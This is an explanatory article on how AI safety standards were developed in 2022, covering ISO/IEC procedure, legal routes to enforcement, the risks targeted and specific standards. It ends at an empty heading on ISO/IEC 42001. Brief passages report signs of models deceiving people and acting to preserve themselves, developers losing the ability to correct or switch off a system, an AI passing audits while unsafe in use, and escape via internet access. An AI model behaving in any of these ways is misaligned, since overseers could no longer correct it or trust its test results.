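# AI safety standards in 2022: which risks they were meant to reduce and how they were developed

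## What is a technical standard, and how can it come to bind an AI developer?

AI safety standards are technical documents meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. They set common vocabulary, tests, working procedures or minimum results for the people who build and sell such systems. In 2022 several organisations were writing them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) ran a joint committee on AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, had its own series, European committees were preparing theirs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. None of these bodies can fine a company or take a product off the market, so any force their documents have comes from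 somebody else.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies on the use of standards. Its Circular A-119 (2016) defines a standard as the "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products", and for the processes and management practices behind them. The standard itself is presumably the document that many people use repeatedly. OMB excludes codes of ethics and professional rules of personal conduct, so an AI company's published list of principles is not a standard under its definition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a report for Canada's national standards body, adds that the practices come out of a consensus and that a recognised body approves the document.

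### Kinds of standard

A terminology standard fixes what words or symbols mean. For example, ISO 4217 defines three-letter currency codes, so banks in Oslo and Osaka both read CAD as Canadian dollars. Shared definitions matter because two engineers who mean different things by "robustness" can't agree on a test for it.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure something but not what result is good enough. The protection factor on a bottle of sunscreen, for example, comes from a standard test. A laboratory spreads a set amount of the product on volunteers' skin, then compares how much ultraviolet light it takes to redden protected and bare skin. A factor of 6 is as valid a result as a factor of 50, because the test method sets no minimum.

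A process standard sets requirements for how people work. If it covers the running of a whole organisation, it is usually called a management-system standard; ISO 9001, on quality management, is a well-known example. A toaster factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has documented procedures, keeps records and investigates its failures, but its toasters may still be mediocre. To rule out bad toasters, a buyer needs a product-performance standard, which sets a result that the product itself must reach. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, limits the shock that reaches a dummy head in a drop test but lets the manufacturer choose the foam.

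OMB tells agencies to prefer, where feasible, standards that state a required result over "prescriptive" ones that specify materials or methods, and notes that many standards mix the two. This preference makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it assumes that someone knows how to measure the result.

People also need a reason to follow a standard. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguished standards that firms follow out of self-interest from those that require outside enforcement. A router maker has every reason to follow the Wi-Fi protocol, because a router that ignores it can't connect to anything. But a firm saves money by ignoring a pollution limit while its neighbours bear the damage, so someone has to monitor compliance and punish violations. Safety standards for basic AI research also need enforcement, and they are an especially hard case because no customer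 buys a research procedure. Cihon thought such a standard was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers themselves.

### How an international standard comes about

The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds that all the main standards bodies develop standards in the same six broad stages. At ISO and IEC, the members are national standards bodies, such as the Standards Council of Canada, and these members hold the votes. A country joins a committee as a participating member, or "P-member", if it wants a say in that committee's work. Other countries only observe. Within each participating country, a "mirror committee" of companies, academics and other interested people works out the national position. An AI company therefore has no vote of its own, though its employees can sit on a mirror committee or serve as experts.

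The current rules are the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), in force since 5 October 2026. The stages came in the same order in 2022, though some of the numbers were different.

1. Proposal. A national body, another committee or one of a few other entitled parties proposes a new project, if possible with a first draft attached. The committee's P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting agree and at least four or five countries, depending on the size of the committee, commit experts to it. An older guide on the website of ISO asks only for a simple majority at this step.
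2. Working draft. A working group of experts writes the text and revises it until they agree. Countries nominate many of these people, but ISO expects them to act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
3. Committee draft. The text goes to the committee's national members, who have at least eight weeks to comment. This is the main stage for arguing over technical content, and the committee must respond to every comment. It may also skip the stage, an option that ISO (2020) already listed in a guide for newcomers.
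4. Enquiry. Every national body, inside the committee or outside it, has 12 weeks to vote. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. It may not vote yes on condition that the text changes.
5. Approval. The national bodies vote once more, over six weeks, on a final draft that nobody may now alter in substance. If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, the project skips this vote.
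6. Publication. ISO and IEC correct any remaining errors and publish within six weeks.

To pass either the enquiry or the approval vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. The second condition also counts votes from countries outside the committee, so countries that took no part in the drafting can decide the outcome. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but fails the second with 30% against. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the nine objections make up only 22.5% of all votes and the draft passes.

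Before those formal votes, the committee works by consensus. ISO/IEC define this as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leadership judges whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important enough part of those interests. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto. The leadership must address their objection, though it need not resolve it.

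As a rule of thumb, an ISO/IEC standard takes about three years to develop. The normal voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing and revising. ISO/IEC now cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) described this as a stricter single limit that replaces several earlier development tracks. The AI committee's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, was already a working draft when Cihon listed the committee's projects in January 2019, and it was published in July 2022.

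Committees can also publish lesser documents more quickly. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing. It may contain requirements, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements or recommendations. A list of AI "standards" may therefore include documents that a developer can learn from but that contain nothing to comply with. In 2019, for example, the AI committee's working group on trustworthiness was drafting three documents, on the robustness of neural networks, on bias and on trustworthiness in general, and all three were Technical Reports.

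### From voluntary text to obligation

For a published standard to become an obligation, there must be some way to tell who has met it, which is called conformity assessment. OMB includes testing, inspection, certification and the supplier's own declaration in this term, and expresses no general preference between a supplier's declaration and an independent check. In certification, an independent body examines the product or organisation and issues a certificate or mark. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent.

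The most direct way for a standard to gain legal force is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation refers to an existing standard. A company that departs from the standard then breaks the law. In a 2022 essay, AI governance researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how this usually happens in the United States. Safety experts in industry informally come to agree on good practices, a private standards organisation turns some of them into a standard, and regulators later write that standard into their rules. Lawmakers then don't have to draft technical requirements themselves, and they rely less on non-expert judgment when deciding which ones to impose.

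Congress wrote this practice into law with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, enacted in 1996. Federal agencies must use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of their own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, and an agency that chooses its own standard has to report why. The Office of Management and Budget counts using a standard as impractical if the standard would be ineffective, or merely less useful than another, which leaves agencies considerable discretion. The process that produces a voluntary consensus standard must be open to interested parties and balanced so that no single interest dominates, and it must include fair procedures and appeals. A safety document that three AI laboratories wrote among themselves would not qualify, although an agency could still adopt it if no suitable consensus standard existed.

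Standards bodies can update their texts faster than governments can amend regulations, which O'Keefe and colleagues count as another advantage. But an American rule incorporates a particular edition of a standard, and companies remain bound to that edition until the agency amends the rule.

The European Union usually works in the opposite order. Legislators first pass a law in general terms, and the European Commission then asks the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the detailed standards. A standard written this way becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to show for themselves that they meet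 those requirements. The standard is therefore formally voluntary, but for most firms, following it is by far the easiest way to sell in Europe. The draft EU AI Act relied on the same arrangement.

Trade law pushes other countries in a similar direction. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate a product must draw on suitable international standards where they exist. Cihon acknowledges that this pressure is limited. By 2015, twenty years after the agreement took effect, member governments had submitted about 25,000 notices of new measures and raised 473 concerns, but he counts only six disputes. The agreement applies to products and the processes that affect them, so it does not cover fundamental research, and scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. Governments can also depart from international standards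 for urgent reasons of safety or national security, which is a large exception for advanced AI.

Buyers can impose a standard by contract, without any new law. A project manager in the US Department of Defense who wants suppliers to follow a standard cites it in the request for proposals, puts it in the contract and later judges the supplier's work against it. A supplier that doesn't follow the standard is then in breach of contract. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers.

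A certificate can be worth having for a firm's reputation even when neither regulators nor buyers insist on it. Cihon's main example is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though the whole process can cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. He adds that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. His caution seems right, since such figures count firms that adopted a procedure and are little guide to how much pollution they avoided.

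Courts and insurers may also give weight to a standard. A court deciding a negligence case asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful people in the trade do. An insurer can use the same evidence to set a premium. Cihon mentions both effects in a single sentence, based partly on a master's thesis he co-wrote about cybersecurity certification, so for AI this was more a plausible expectation than an observed pattern. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, there were firmer hints from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States. It had repeatedly implied that following "independent standards" on AI might help a company show that it obeyed existing law, or might even be necessary.

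Few of these routes applied to AI developers in 2022. OpenAI had been selling access to its large language model GPT-3 since 2020, and Google announced a larger model, PaLM, in April 2022, but hardly any law dealt with AI specifically. The EU's act was still a proposal, and Canada's government introduced its own AI bill only that June. According to a January 2023 report by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a comprehensive set of international AI standards and conformity checks had "yet to fully emerge". Canada was launching a trial whose first stage paired one certification body with one AI developer or user, using a standard that was still a draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the committees did nearly all of that year's drafting before the general public had tried a chatbot of this kind.

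## Which risks were AI safety standards meant to reduce?

People who called for AI safety standards in 2022 wanted to reduce different risks. The standards committees mostly worked on ordinary products, such as a robot that might injure a worker or a recruitment tool that might discriminate. A smaller group of researchers wanted standards that would prevent catastrophes from far more capable systems. Many of them also hoped that shared rules would stop companies and countries from neglecting safety to get ahead of one another. A standard that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. For example, a bias test for credit-scoring software won't show whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen.

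### Harm from ordinary AI products

*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that people expected the work at ISO and IEEE to make AI systems safer, more secure and more robust, to provide explanations of how those systems reach decisions, and to reduce bias in the decisions. When Cihon listed IEEE's work in January 2019, it already had separate projects on data privacy, algorithmic bias and "fail-safe" design, which makes a system fall back to a harmless state when something goes wrong. Cihon thought that IEEE's projects mainly addressed ethical concerns, while those at ISO and IEC mainly made markets more efficient.

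Engineers had the most experience reducing the risk of physical injury. Functional safety is the discipline that sets tolerable rates of dangerous failure for control systems, such as the one that stops a factory press when a worker reaches into it. Its main standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and functions at higher levels must fail less often. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at level 2 or above. AI makes software harder to understand and test, and makes it harder to show that the software meets its specification, has no design faults and behaves predictably. Standards for computers in nuclear plants and for aircraft software likewise keep AI out of the most critical functions. These standards reduced the risk by excluding AI, so they gave little help to engineers who wanted to use machine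 learning safely in a critical system.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) drew seven lessons from engineers who had studied accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. Dobbe complained that people had no agreed way to diagnose or eliminate the hazards of new AI systems. He thought AI safety needs changes in how organisations manage and govern a system as well as in its design. A standard that tests only the product would miss many of these changes.

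Cihon was less worried about some of these products, because companies have a reason not to sell products that endanger their own customers. He expected makers of self-driving cars, for example, to take an interest in safety standards without prompting from AI researchers. His argument is weaker for discrimination, because employers buy recruitment software but rejected applicants suffer if it is unfair.

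### Catastrophe from advanced AI

A later bill analysis for the California State Assembly separates two groups of risks that people often discuss together. The first comes from software that helps decide who gets a job, medical care or a prison sentence. This software can automate discrimination and wrongful refusals, risks the analysis calls concrete and common. The second comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models could help people create biological and chemical weapons, and some safety researchers have found signs of models deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves.

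Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through large-scale misuse of this kind. A single fault could also do damage in many places at once, because hospitals, banks and power companies may all build their software on the same general-purpose model. Developers might also create a system so capable that they could no longer correct it or switch it off. Conventional product standards are poorly suited to all three risks because they usually assume that the maker knows what the product is for and who will use it.

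O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about these dangers in an August 2022 essay on "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. They wanted people to identify technical measures that make catastrophic failures less likely, and then ensure that developers of the most advanced systems adopt them, for instance through a legal mandate. Meanwhile, Tony Barrett and colleagues were trying to get guidance on high-consequence risks into NIST's framework.

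Some standards might serve both purposes. Cihon suggested that standards for secure, explainable and fail-safe systems could reduce long-term risks if they moved funding away from opaque and unsafe methods. This could work only if buyers valued those qualities enough to turn down a more capable model that lacked them.

### Competition that rewards cutting corners

A developer that knows how to work safely may still skip safety work to avoid delay. In *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, the online summary of his report, Cihon warned that laboratories might race one another and invest too little in safety. Governments were rushing to publish national AI strategies at the time, and he feared that they would also compete to attract AI companies by keeping regulation light. Officials might relax the rules because a company could leave, even if it never threatened to.

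Cihon acknowledged in a footnote that researchers don't often observe such races to the bottom, because companies are slow to move and governments are slow to change their policies. He thought the stakes in AI made this inertia less likely, but he had no example from AI to support this prediction.

Much of the early interest in standards as a remedy came from groups that studied long-term risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published Cihon's report, described standards as "ground rules" for market and international competition in AI. After a US executive order of February 2019 told NIST to plan the government's part in AI standards, the institute sent NIST a joint comment with the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They adopted the US government's definition of a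 standard but read it broadly enough to include industry guidelines on best practice, which let them count safety practices that no standards body had yet approved.

### Cihon's case for international standards

Cihon's report made the fullest early argument that international standards could help with competition between laboratories. A laboratory that suspects its rivals of skipping safety tests has a reason to skip its own. If all the laboratories publicly and credibly commit to the same standard, each learns something about how the others work without seeing their research. Cihon valued this partial openness because full publication can itself be dangerous, a concern that had led OpenAI to release only a limited version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

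As precedents for building trust between states, Cihon pointed to treaties on nuclear tests and the environment, in which countries first agreed on definitions or measurements and later accepted stronger obligations. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, set out a framework, and countries around the world then adopted and enforced the Montreal Protocol. Commercial interests also helped. The American manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global agreement that would restrict its foreign competitors too, but only after the United States had imposed binding rules on ozone-depleting chemicals. Cihon expected multinational AI companies to behave in the same way once one large country had written a standard into law.

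He also sketched two standards that nobody was writing yet. One would ask researchers to complete a checklist before they began a project, recording exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust against unexpected conditions, and how they would monitor and control it. A more developed version would sort projects into risk levels and set practices for each level. Outside certifiers would check the riskiest projects, perhaps by monitoring in real time how researchers used large amounts of computing hardware.

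The other standard would set a single worldwide method for measuring what AI systems can do. Cihon compared it to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement. Governments can't agree to limit or inspect dangerous systems if they disagree about which systems are dangerous. He accepted that this standard would have to wait for basic research.

Cihon also hoped that standards would change how researchers think about safety. In one of his examples, software prompts a researcher to address safety risks before she can train a model, and repetition makes this a habit. Researchers may instead learn to click through such prompts without reading them, as people do with cookie notices on websites.

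One objection to Cihon's plan is that standards can speed up AI development. Common formats and procedures make AI cheaper to deploy, and the profits pay for more research. Cihon conceded this but expected enforced safety practices and greater trust to compensate. He did not estimate which effect would be larger. He also argued, more practically, that standards bodies would make the industry more efficient whether or not safety researchers joined them.

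### Why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to start early

Three years later, O'Keefe and colleagues took up Cihon's call and argued that if American regulators borrowed existing standards for AI, as they often do in other fields, the standards available at the time would largely determine what the law required. Standards take years to write, and new institutions for writing them would take years to build. The law might therefore leave out a good safety practice because nobody had turned it into a standard in time.

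The essay's central claim was that safety standards "can and will be the building blocks" of much future AI regulation, and it added that further analysis of this claim could be valuable. As signs that governments would rely on standards for AI, it cited the proposed EU AI Act and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, which had announced that it would prioritise cooperation on AI standards.

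They listed several drawbacks of private standard-setting, including slow procedures and the risk that industry would capture the process. They claimed only that much safety law comes about this way, so people who care about advanced AI should prepare for it. By their own account, lawmakers can also write a safety measure directly into a statute or let an agency choose one, so a practice that missed the standards process could still become law.

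Standards could be useful even without legislation. People could judge developers against an agreed minimum, and a laboratory could follow a written procedure instead of working out its own. US law also gives special antitrust protection to genuine standard-setting, which makes it less risky for competitors to cooperate on safety.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought some practices were nearly ready to be standardized. They said companies, academics and civil-society groups already endorsed, or were willing to discuss, "fairly concrete measures" on safety, social impact and alignment (getting a system to act in line with human values) for every stage of an AI system's life. Not all of these measures deserved a formal standard, since writing one is slow and expensive. Training and testing methods that could reliably align an advanced system were further off, because researchers had not yet developed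 them.

Cihon replied in the comments that the candidates were promising, but he wanted to know how many safety experts supported them. He proposed a recurring survey on how mature each practice was and how urgently it needed a standard. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) later came close to this. The survey went to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. For each of the following practices, 98% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly:

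- risk assessments before a model's release
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a weapon
- audits of models by third parties
- safety restrictions on how people may use a model
- red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave

### From a written standard to fewer accidents

By 2024, standards were widely seen as a necessary precondition for safe frontier AI, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. This view assumes that someone can find a practice that lowers risk, that a committee can describe it precisely enough for others to follow, and that developers will adopt it, by choice or because a law or customer requires it. It also assumes that accidents will become rarer or less severe as a result.

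The survey is good evidence that experts could name practices they liked, but much weaker evidence that those practices work. Respondents on average agreed with all 50 statements, so the results do little to distinguish mature practices from merely sensible ideas. Experts can also easily agree that a laboratory should evaluate dangerous capabilities without agreeing on how. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* later collected nine sets of practices and still called them "emerging". Under one of them, developers would set risk thresholds before building more capable models and commit in advance to specific precautions.

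O'Keefe and colleagues expected standardisation to turn vague and inconsistent practices into precise text. A committee can do this for practices that people already understand, but it can't supply missing knowledge. *Setting Standards*, a paper on managing public health and safety risks, sets three conditions for standards to control a hazardous technology. A general rule must work better than case-by-case decisions, the people writing the rule must have a defensible way to balance risk against other concerns, and they must translate that balance faithfully into working requirements. According to the paper, people rarely develop and enforce standards this systematically, and standards "often miss their mark". In 2022, all three conditions were still assumptions for advanced AI. People had not agreed, for example, on how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for a useful model.

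The best evidence was about adoption, though it came from other fields. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017. An employee of a self-driving car developer told Cihon that every team there cited the functional safety standard in its safety strategy. Both cases show that an international standard can be widely used in the technology industry. But ISO/IEC 27001 helps companies win customers, which a safety rule for AI research is unlikely to do. Cihon noted that researchers had done little research on how standards spread in practice.

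*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, found that adoption of formal AI standards was still uncommon, partly because companies faced a patchwork of faster, unofficial industry frameworks. Leading developers did adopt some common practices outside the standards bodies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, compares company policies studied in August 2024. Every policy set capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons, and promised stronger security as a model approached them.

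Written promises did not always lead to thorough testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of the seven companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. One reviewer thought that even their tests fell short of basic standards of risk assessment. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about them, still noted a lack of relevant standards for frontier AI, whereas carmakers could rely on ISO 26262.

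The last step, from adoption to fewer accidents, had the least support. Neither Cihon nor O'Keefe and colleagues compared accident rates before and after a standard. In the comments on Cihon's online summary, a reader asked for past examples of international technical standards that companies had widely followed and that had prevented harm at a reasonable cost. The only person who replied had worked on energy-efficiency standards and described how they spread between countries, but gave no figures for harm prevented. One forum thread can't settle the question, and good evidence may well exist for cars or aircraft. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards* later gathered several dozen studies, on subjects from aviation to eco-labels, but it was a list of links and drew no overall conclusions.

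An AI developer could also pass an auditor's test without making its system safe in use. Another reader, commenting on the 2022 essay, asked what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for transformative AI. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the legal limits in the laboratory because their software recognised the test, but they polluted far more on the road.

Someone has to investigate accidents to learn whether a standard prevents them. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) points out that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes. If a robotic lawnmower injures a child, no agency has to find out what failed and how to prevent it from happening again.

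Catastrophic risk is even harder to address through standards, because safety standards in other industries draw on long experience of failure, and no catastrophe from advanced AI had occurred. People who hoped to prevent one therefore had to look for indirect benefits. One supporter of the 2022 essay hoped standards would steer research towards safer methods, restrict AI systems' internet access so that a dangerous one could not escape control so quickly, and give countries a common basis for monitoring one another. The supporter did not expect standards to explain how to align an advanced system. Researchers can check at least some of these benefits without waiting for a disaster, for example by testing whether the restrictions on a system's internet access work.

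## Which AI standards were being written in 2022, and what did each kind specify?

The standards being written in 2022 ranged from a dictionary of AI terms to a method for arguing that a driverless car is safe enough for the road. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42, was the most active. At the end of 2020, ISO counted six published standards and 22 in development under this committee, with 31 countries participating. IEEE, the European standards organisation ETSI and the American safety organisation UL also had their own texts.

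The table sorts the main documents by kind. For the AI committee's work, the last column follows ISO's project list as of June 2026.

| Standard | Body | Kind | What it requires or describes | End of 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO, IEC | Terminology | Defines AI terms and concepts | Published July 2022 | Published; amendment on generative AI in draft |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | ISO, IEC | Descriptive framework | Describes the parts of a machine-learning system | Published 2022 | Published; amendment on generative AI in draft |
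| ISO/IEC 38507 | ISO, IEC | Governance guidance | Advises boards on overseeing AI | Published 2022 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO, IEC | Risk-management guidance | Adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI | Draft, past the enquiry stage | Published February 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO, IEC | Management system | Requires an organisation to set up, audit and improve its AI processes | Draft, open for public comment | Published December 2023 |
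| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | ISO, IEC | Technical Report | Surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Published March 2021 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | ISO, IEC | Test method | Explains how to prove robustness mathematically | Draft | Published August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO, IEC | Technical Report | Describes the use of AI in and around safety functions | In drafting | Published January 2024; specification with requirements in draft |
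| IEEE 7000 | IEEE | Process | Requires engineers to turn people's values into design requirements | Published 2021 | Published |
| IEEE 7001 | IEEE | Product property | Defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems | Published 2022 | Published |
| Reports on securing AI | ETSI | Technical reports | Describe attacks on AI systems and defences against them | Several published | Baseline requirements published 2025 |
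| UL 4600 | UL | Product safety | Requires a safety case for an autonomous product | Second edition, 2022 | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | ISO | Product safety | Covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without any fault | Published June 2022 | Published |

Most of these documents define terms, give advice or describe methods. Several of those that contain requirements apply to how people work, and hardly any set a minimum result that an AI product must reach.

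### Vocabulary and advice for boards

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a free 60-page document. Its influence comes mainly through other standards. The risk guidance and the management-system standard both rely on its definitions, so a company has to consult ISO/IEC 22989 to find out whether it counts as an AI "producer" or "provider".

ISO/IEC 23053 describes how the parts of a machine-learning system fit together. Readers of the management-system standard can use it to help with choosing tools, preparing data and dealing with drift, in which a model performs worse over time because the data it receives in use have changed.

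ISO and IEC published both texts months before ChatGPT was released. They later began an amendment on generative AI for each, but neither amendment had been published as of June 2026. By then, engineers had been waiting more than three years for internationally agreed terms for this technology.

ISO/IEC 38507 is for the people who govern an organisation. A board normally decides how much risk to accept and leaves managers to find and treat individual risks. AI may change what the board needs to decide. For example, a bank's directors might have to decide whether software may refuse a loan without human review before managers can choose an acceptable error rate.

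### Ethical design and transparency

IEEE 7000 is a process standard for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system. Engineers identify the people the system will affect, find out which values matter to them, rank those values and translate them into requirements designers can use. A team building a monitor for elderly patients might start with "dignity" and end with a rule that the camera stays off in the bathroom. The standard prescribes this process but leaves the choice of values to the project team, so two teams can follow it and build quite different products.

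IEEE 7001 is more specific about the product. It defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators, because they need different information. An elderly patient may want to ask a care robot why it did something, while an investigator needs a record of what the robot sensed and decided. A buyer can write a level into a contract and check whether the robot reaches it, which makes the standard much closer to a testable requirement than most of the other texts, although a robot that explains itself perfectly may still be dangerous.

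The ISO/IEC committee also published an overview of ethical and societal concerns, TR 24368, which Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates to August 2022. A separate document on how to address such concerns was awaiting final approval in June 2026.

### Robustness, functional safety and security

A robust system performs about as well on new data as on its training data. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) gives background on existing ways to assess this in neural networks, such as statistical tests. The second part covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. By 2022 it was a Draft International Standard, which ranks above a Technical Report.

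The published version, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers four properties. For a network that recognises road signs, stability concerns whether it still reports a stop sign when the picture gets slightly darker, and sensitivity concerns how much its output shifts as the picture changes. Relevance concerns which parts of the picture determine the answer, since a network that relies on the trees behind the sign will fail on another road. Reachability applies to a network that acts repeatedly, such as one that steers a car, and concerns whether its actions could ever bring the car into a dangerous state.

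These proofs cover only the range of inputs that someone has specified. It is easy to define "slightly darker" for a photograph but much harder to define every harmless variation of a question to a chatbot, so the method suits narrow systems best.

Functional safety had a more obvious gap to fill, since its main standard, IEC 61508, advised against AI in all but the least demanding safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three situations:

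- AI performs the safety function itself, such as a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand.
- Conventional equipment guards a machine that AI controls, such as a light barrier around an AI-controlled robot arm.
- Engineers use AI to help design a safety function that may contain no AI at all.

The distinction is useful because the conventional guard doesn't depend on anyone understanding the AI. A factory can let a poorly understood network move a robot arm if a simple, well-tested switch cuts the power when a person comes near. The approach works only where engineers can recognise danger from outside the system and know a safe state to put it in. Stopping is a safe state for a robot arm, but not for an aircraft in flight.

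The committee was still circulating a draft of the report in September 2023, and the final version came out in January 2024. A Technical Report can't contain requirements, but the planned successor, TS 22440, will have a part for them. In June 2026, all three parts of TS 22440 were still committee drafts. Engineers who wanted to use machine learning in a safety function in 2022 therefore had to wait at least four more years for international requirements from this project.

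Security experts focused on how AI systems could be attacked. ETSI set up a group on securing AI in 2019, and its first reports described the problem and possible defences. An attacker can poison training data so that a model learns the wrong thing, craft an input that fools a finished model, or reconstruct a secret model from its answers. By the end of 2022 the group had also covered the supply of training data and the role of hardware. Its reports set no requirements. ETSI later replaced the group with a permanent technical committee, and in 2025 it published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as TS 104 223.

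### Autonomous products

Two texts dealt mainly with vehicles. One of them, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. For example, a working camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Older car-safety standards focused on components that break, so they were poorly suited to software that can misjudge a scene without breaking. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for such situations, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

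UL 4600 requires the maker of an autonomous product to present a safety case, an argument that the product is safe, and lists the topics it must address. UL published the first edition in 2020, before most of the other texts existed. Standards for carmakers were further along than standards for AI in general, partly because carmakers could build on decades of accident records and a fairly settled idea of what a car is for.

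### How ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk for any kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management* (2023), follows it clause by clause and adds advice where the committee thought AI made a difference. Readers need both documents. For instance, the ISO/IEC 23894 clause on integrating risk management into an organisation is a single sentence stating that the corresponding clause of ISO 31000 applies.

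ISO 31000 has three main parts: principles, an organisational framework and a step-by-step process. Of its eight principles, three carry over to AI with no additional guidance. These are that risk management should be integrated into everything the organisation does, structured, and customised to its circumstances. The other five receive additions:

- Inclusive. Organisations should talk to people inside and outside who have a stake in the system. These people can help to define fairness, point out cases that the data represent badly and say where a human should supervise.
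- Dynamic. Some AI systems keep learning in use, and laws and customers' expectations change quickly too, so organisations need a way to spot new risks as they emerge.
- Best available information. Developers should keep track of how people use their systems, although contracts and intellectual property may limit what they can find out.
- Human and cultural factors. Organisations should look at how a system interacts with existing social patterns and affects matters such as privacy, employment and human rights.
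- Continual improvement. Organisations should follow new research and learn from the successes and failures of other AI systems.

The framework part contains similar additions. When an organisation studies its surroundings, it should consider AI-specific laws and ethical guidelines, the social and political effects of AI, and who owns the training data. The law firm CMS wrote in spring 2022, in *Proposed ISO Standard on Risk Management of AI*, that the draft also covered effects inside the organisation, such as staff losing skills once a machine does their work.

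A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays could use the process part as follows. It first describes the purpose of the software and the people it affects, then sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. Next it identifies what could go wrong, such as the software missing tumours in kinds of patients who are rare in the training data, or radiologists getting out of practice. The hospital estimates how likely and how serious each outcome is, compares the results with its criteria and decides what to do, such as having a radiologist also read every scan. Afterwards it monitors the system, keeps records and repeats the assessment when something changes. An annex maps these steps to the stages of an AI system's life.

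The document contains only general guidance, with no requirements for an auditor to check. It is useful because it gives a hospital with no experience of AI a reasonable list of things to think about.

Another difficulty is that ISO 31000 counts both good and bad departures from an organisation's objectives as risk, while safety engineers use the word only for possible harm. ISO/IEC 23894 notes that this difference often causes confusion. Defining risk by an organisation's objectives can also affect its priorities. A company that does so will easily notice a threat to its revenue, but will give less weight to harm to strangers unless it has made their safety one of its objectives. The guidance partly corrects for this by mentioning risks to individuals and societies.

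According to CMS, the 2022 draft was not meant for managing the specific risks of products that use AI for objectives such as safety and security. The enquiry stage was over by then, and the working group was settling the remaining comments before deciding whether to proceed to approval or hold a second enquiry. ISO and IEC published the standard on 6 February 2023, and its scope does not exclude those product risks.

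### ISO/IEC 42001 and the plan-do-check-act cycle

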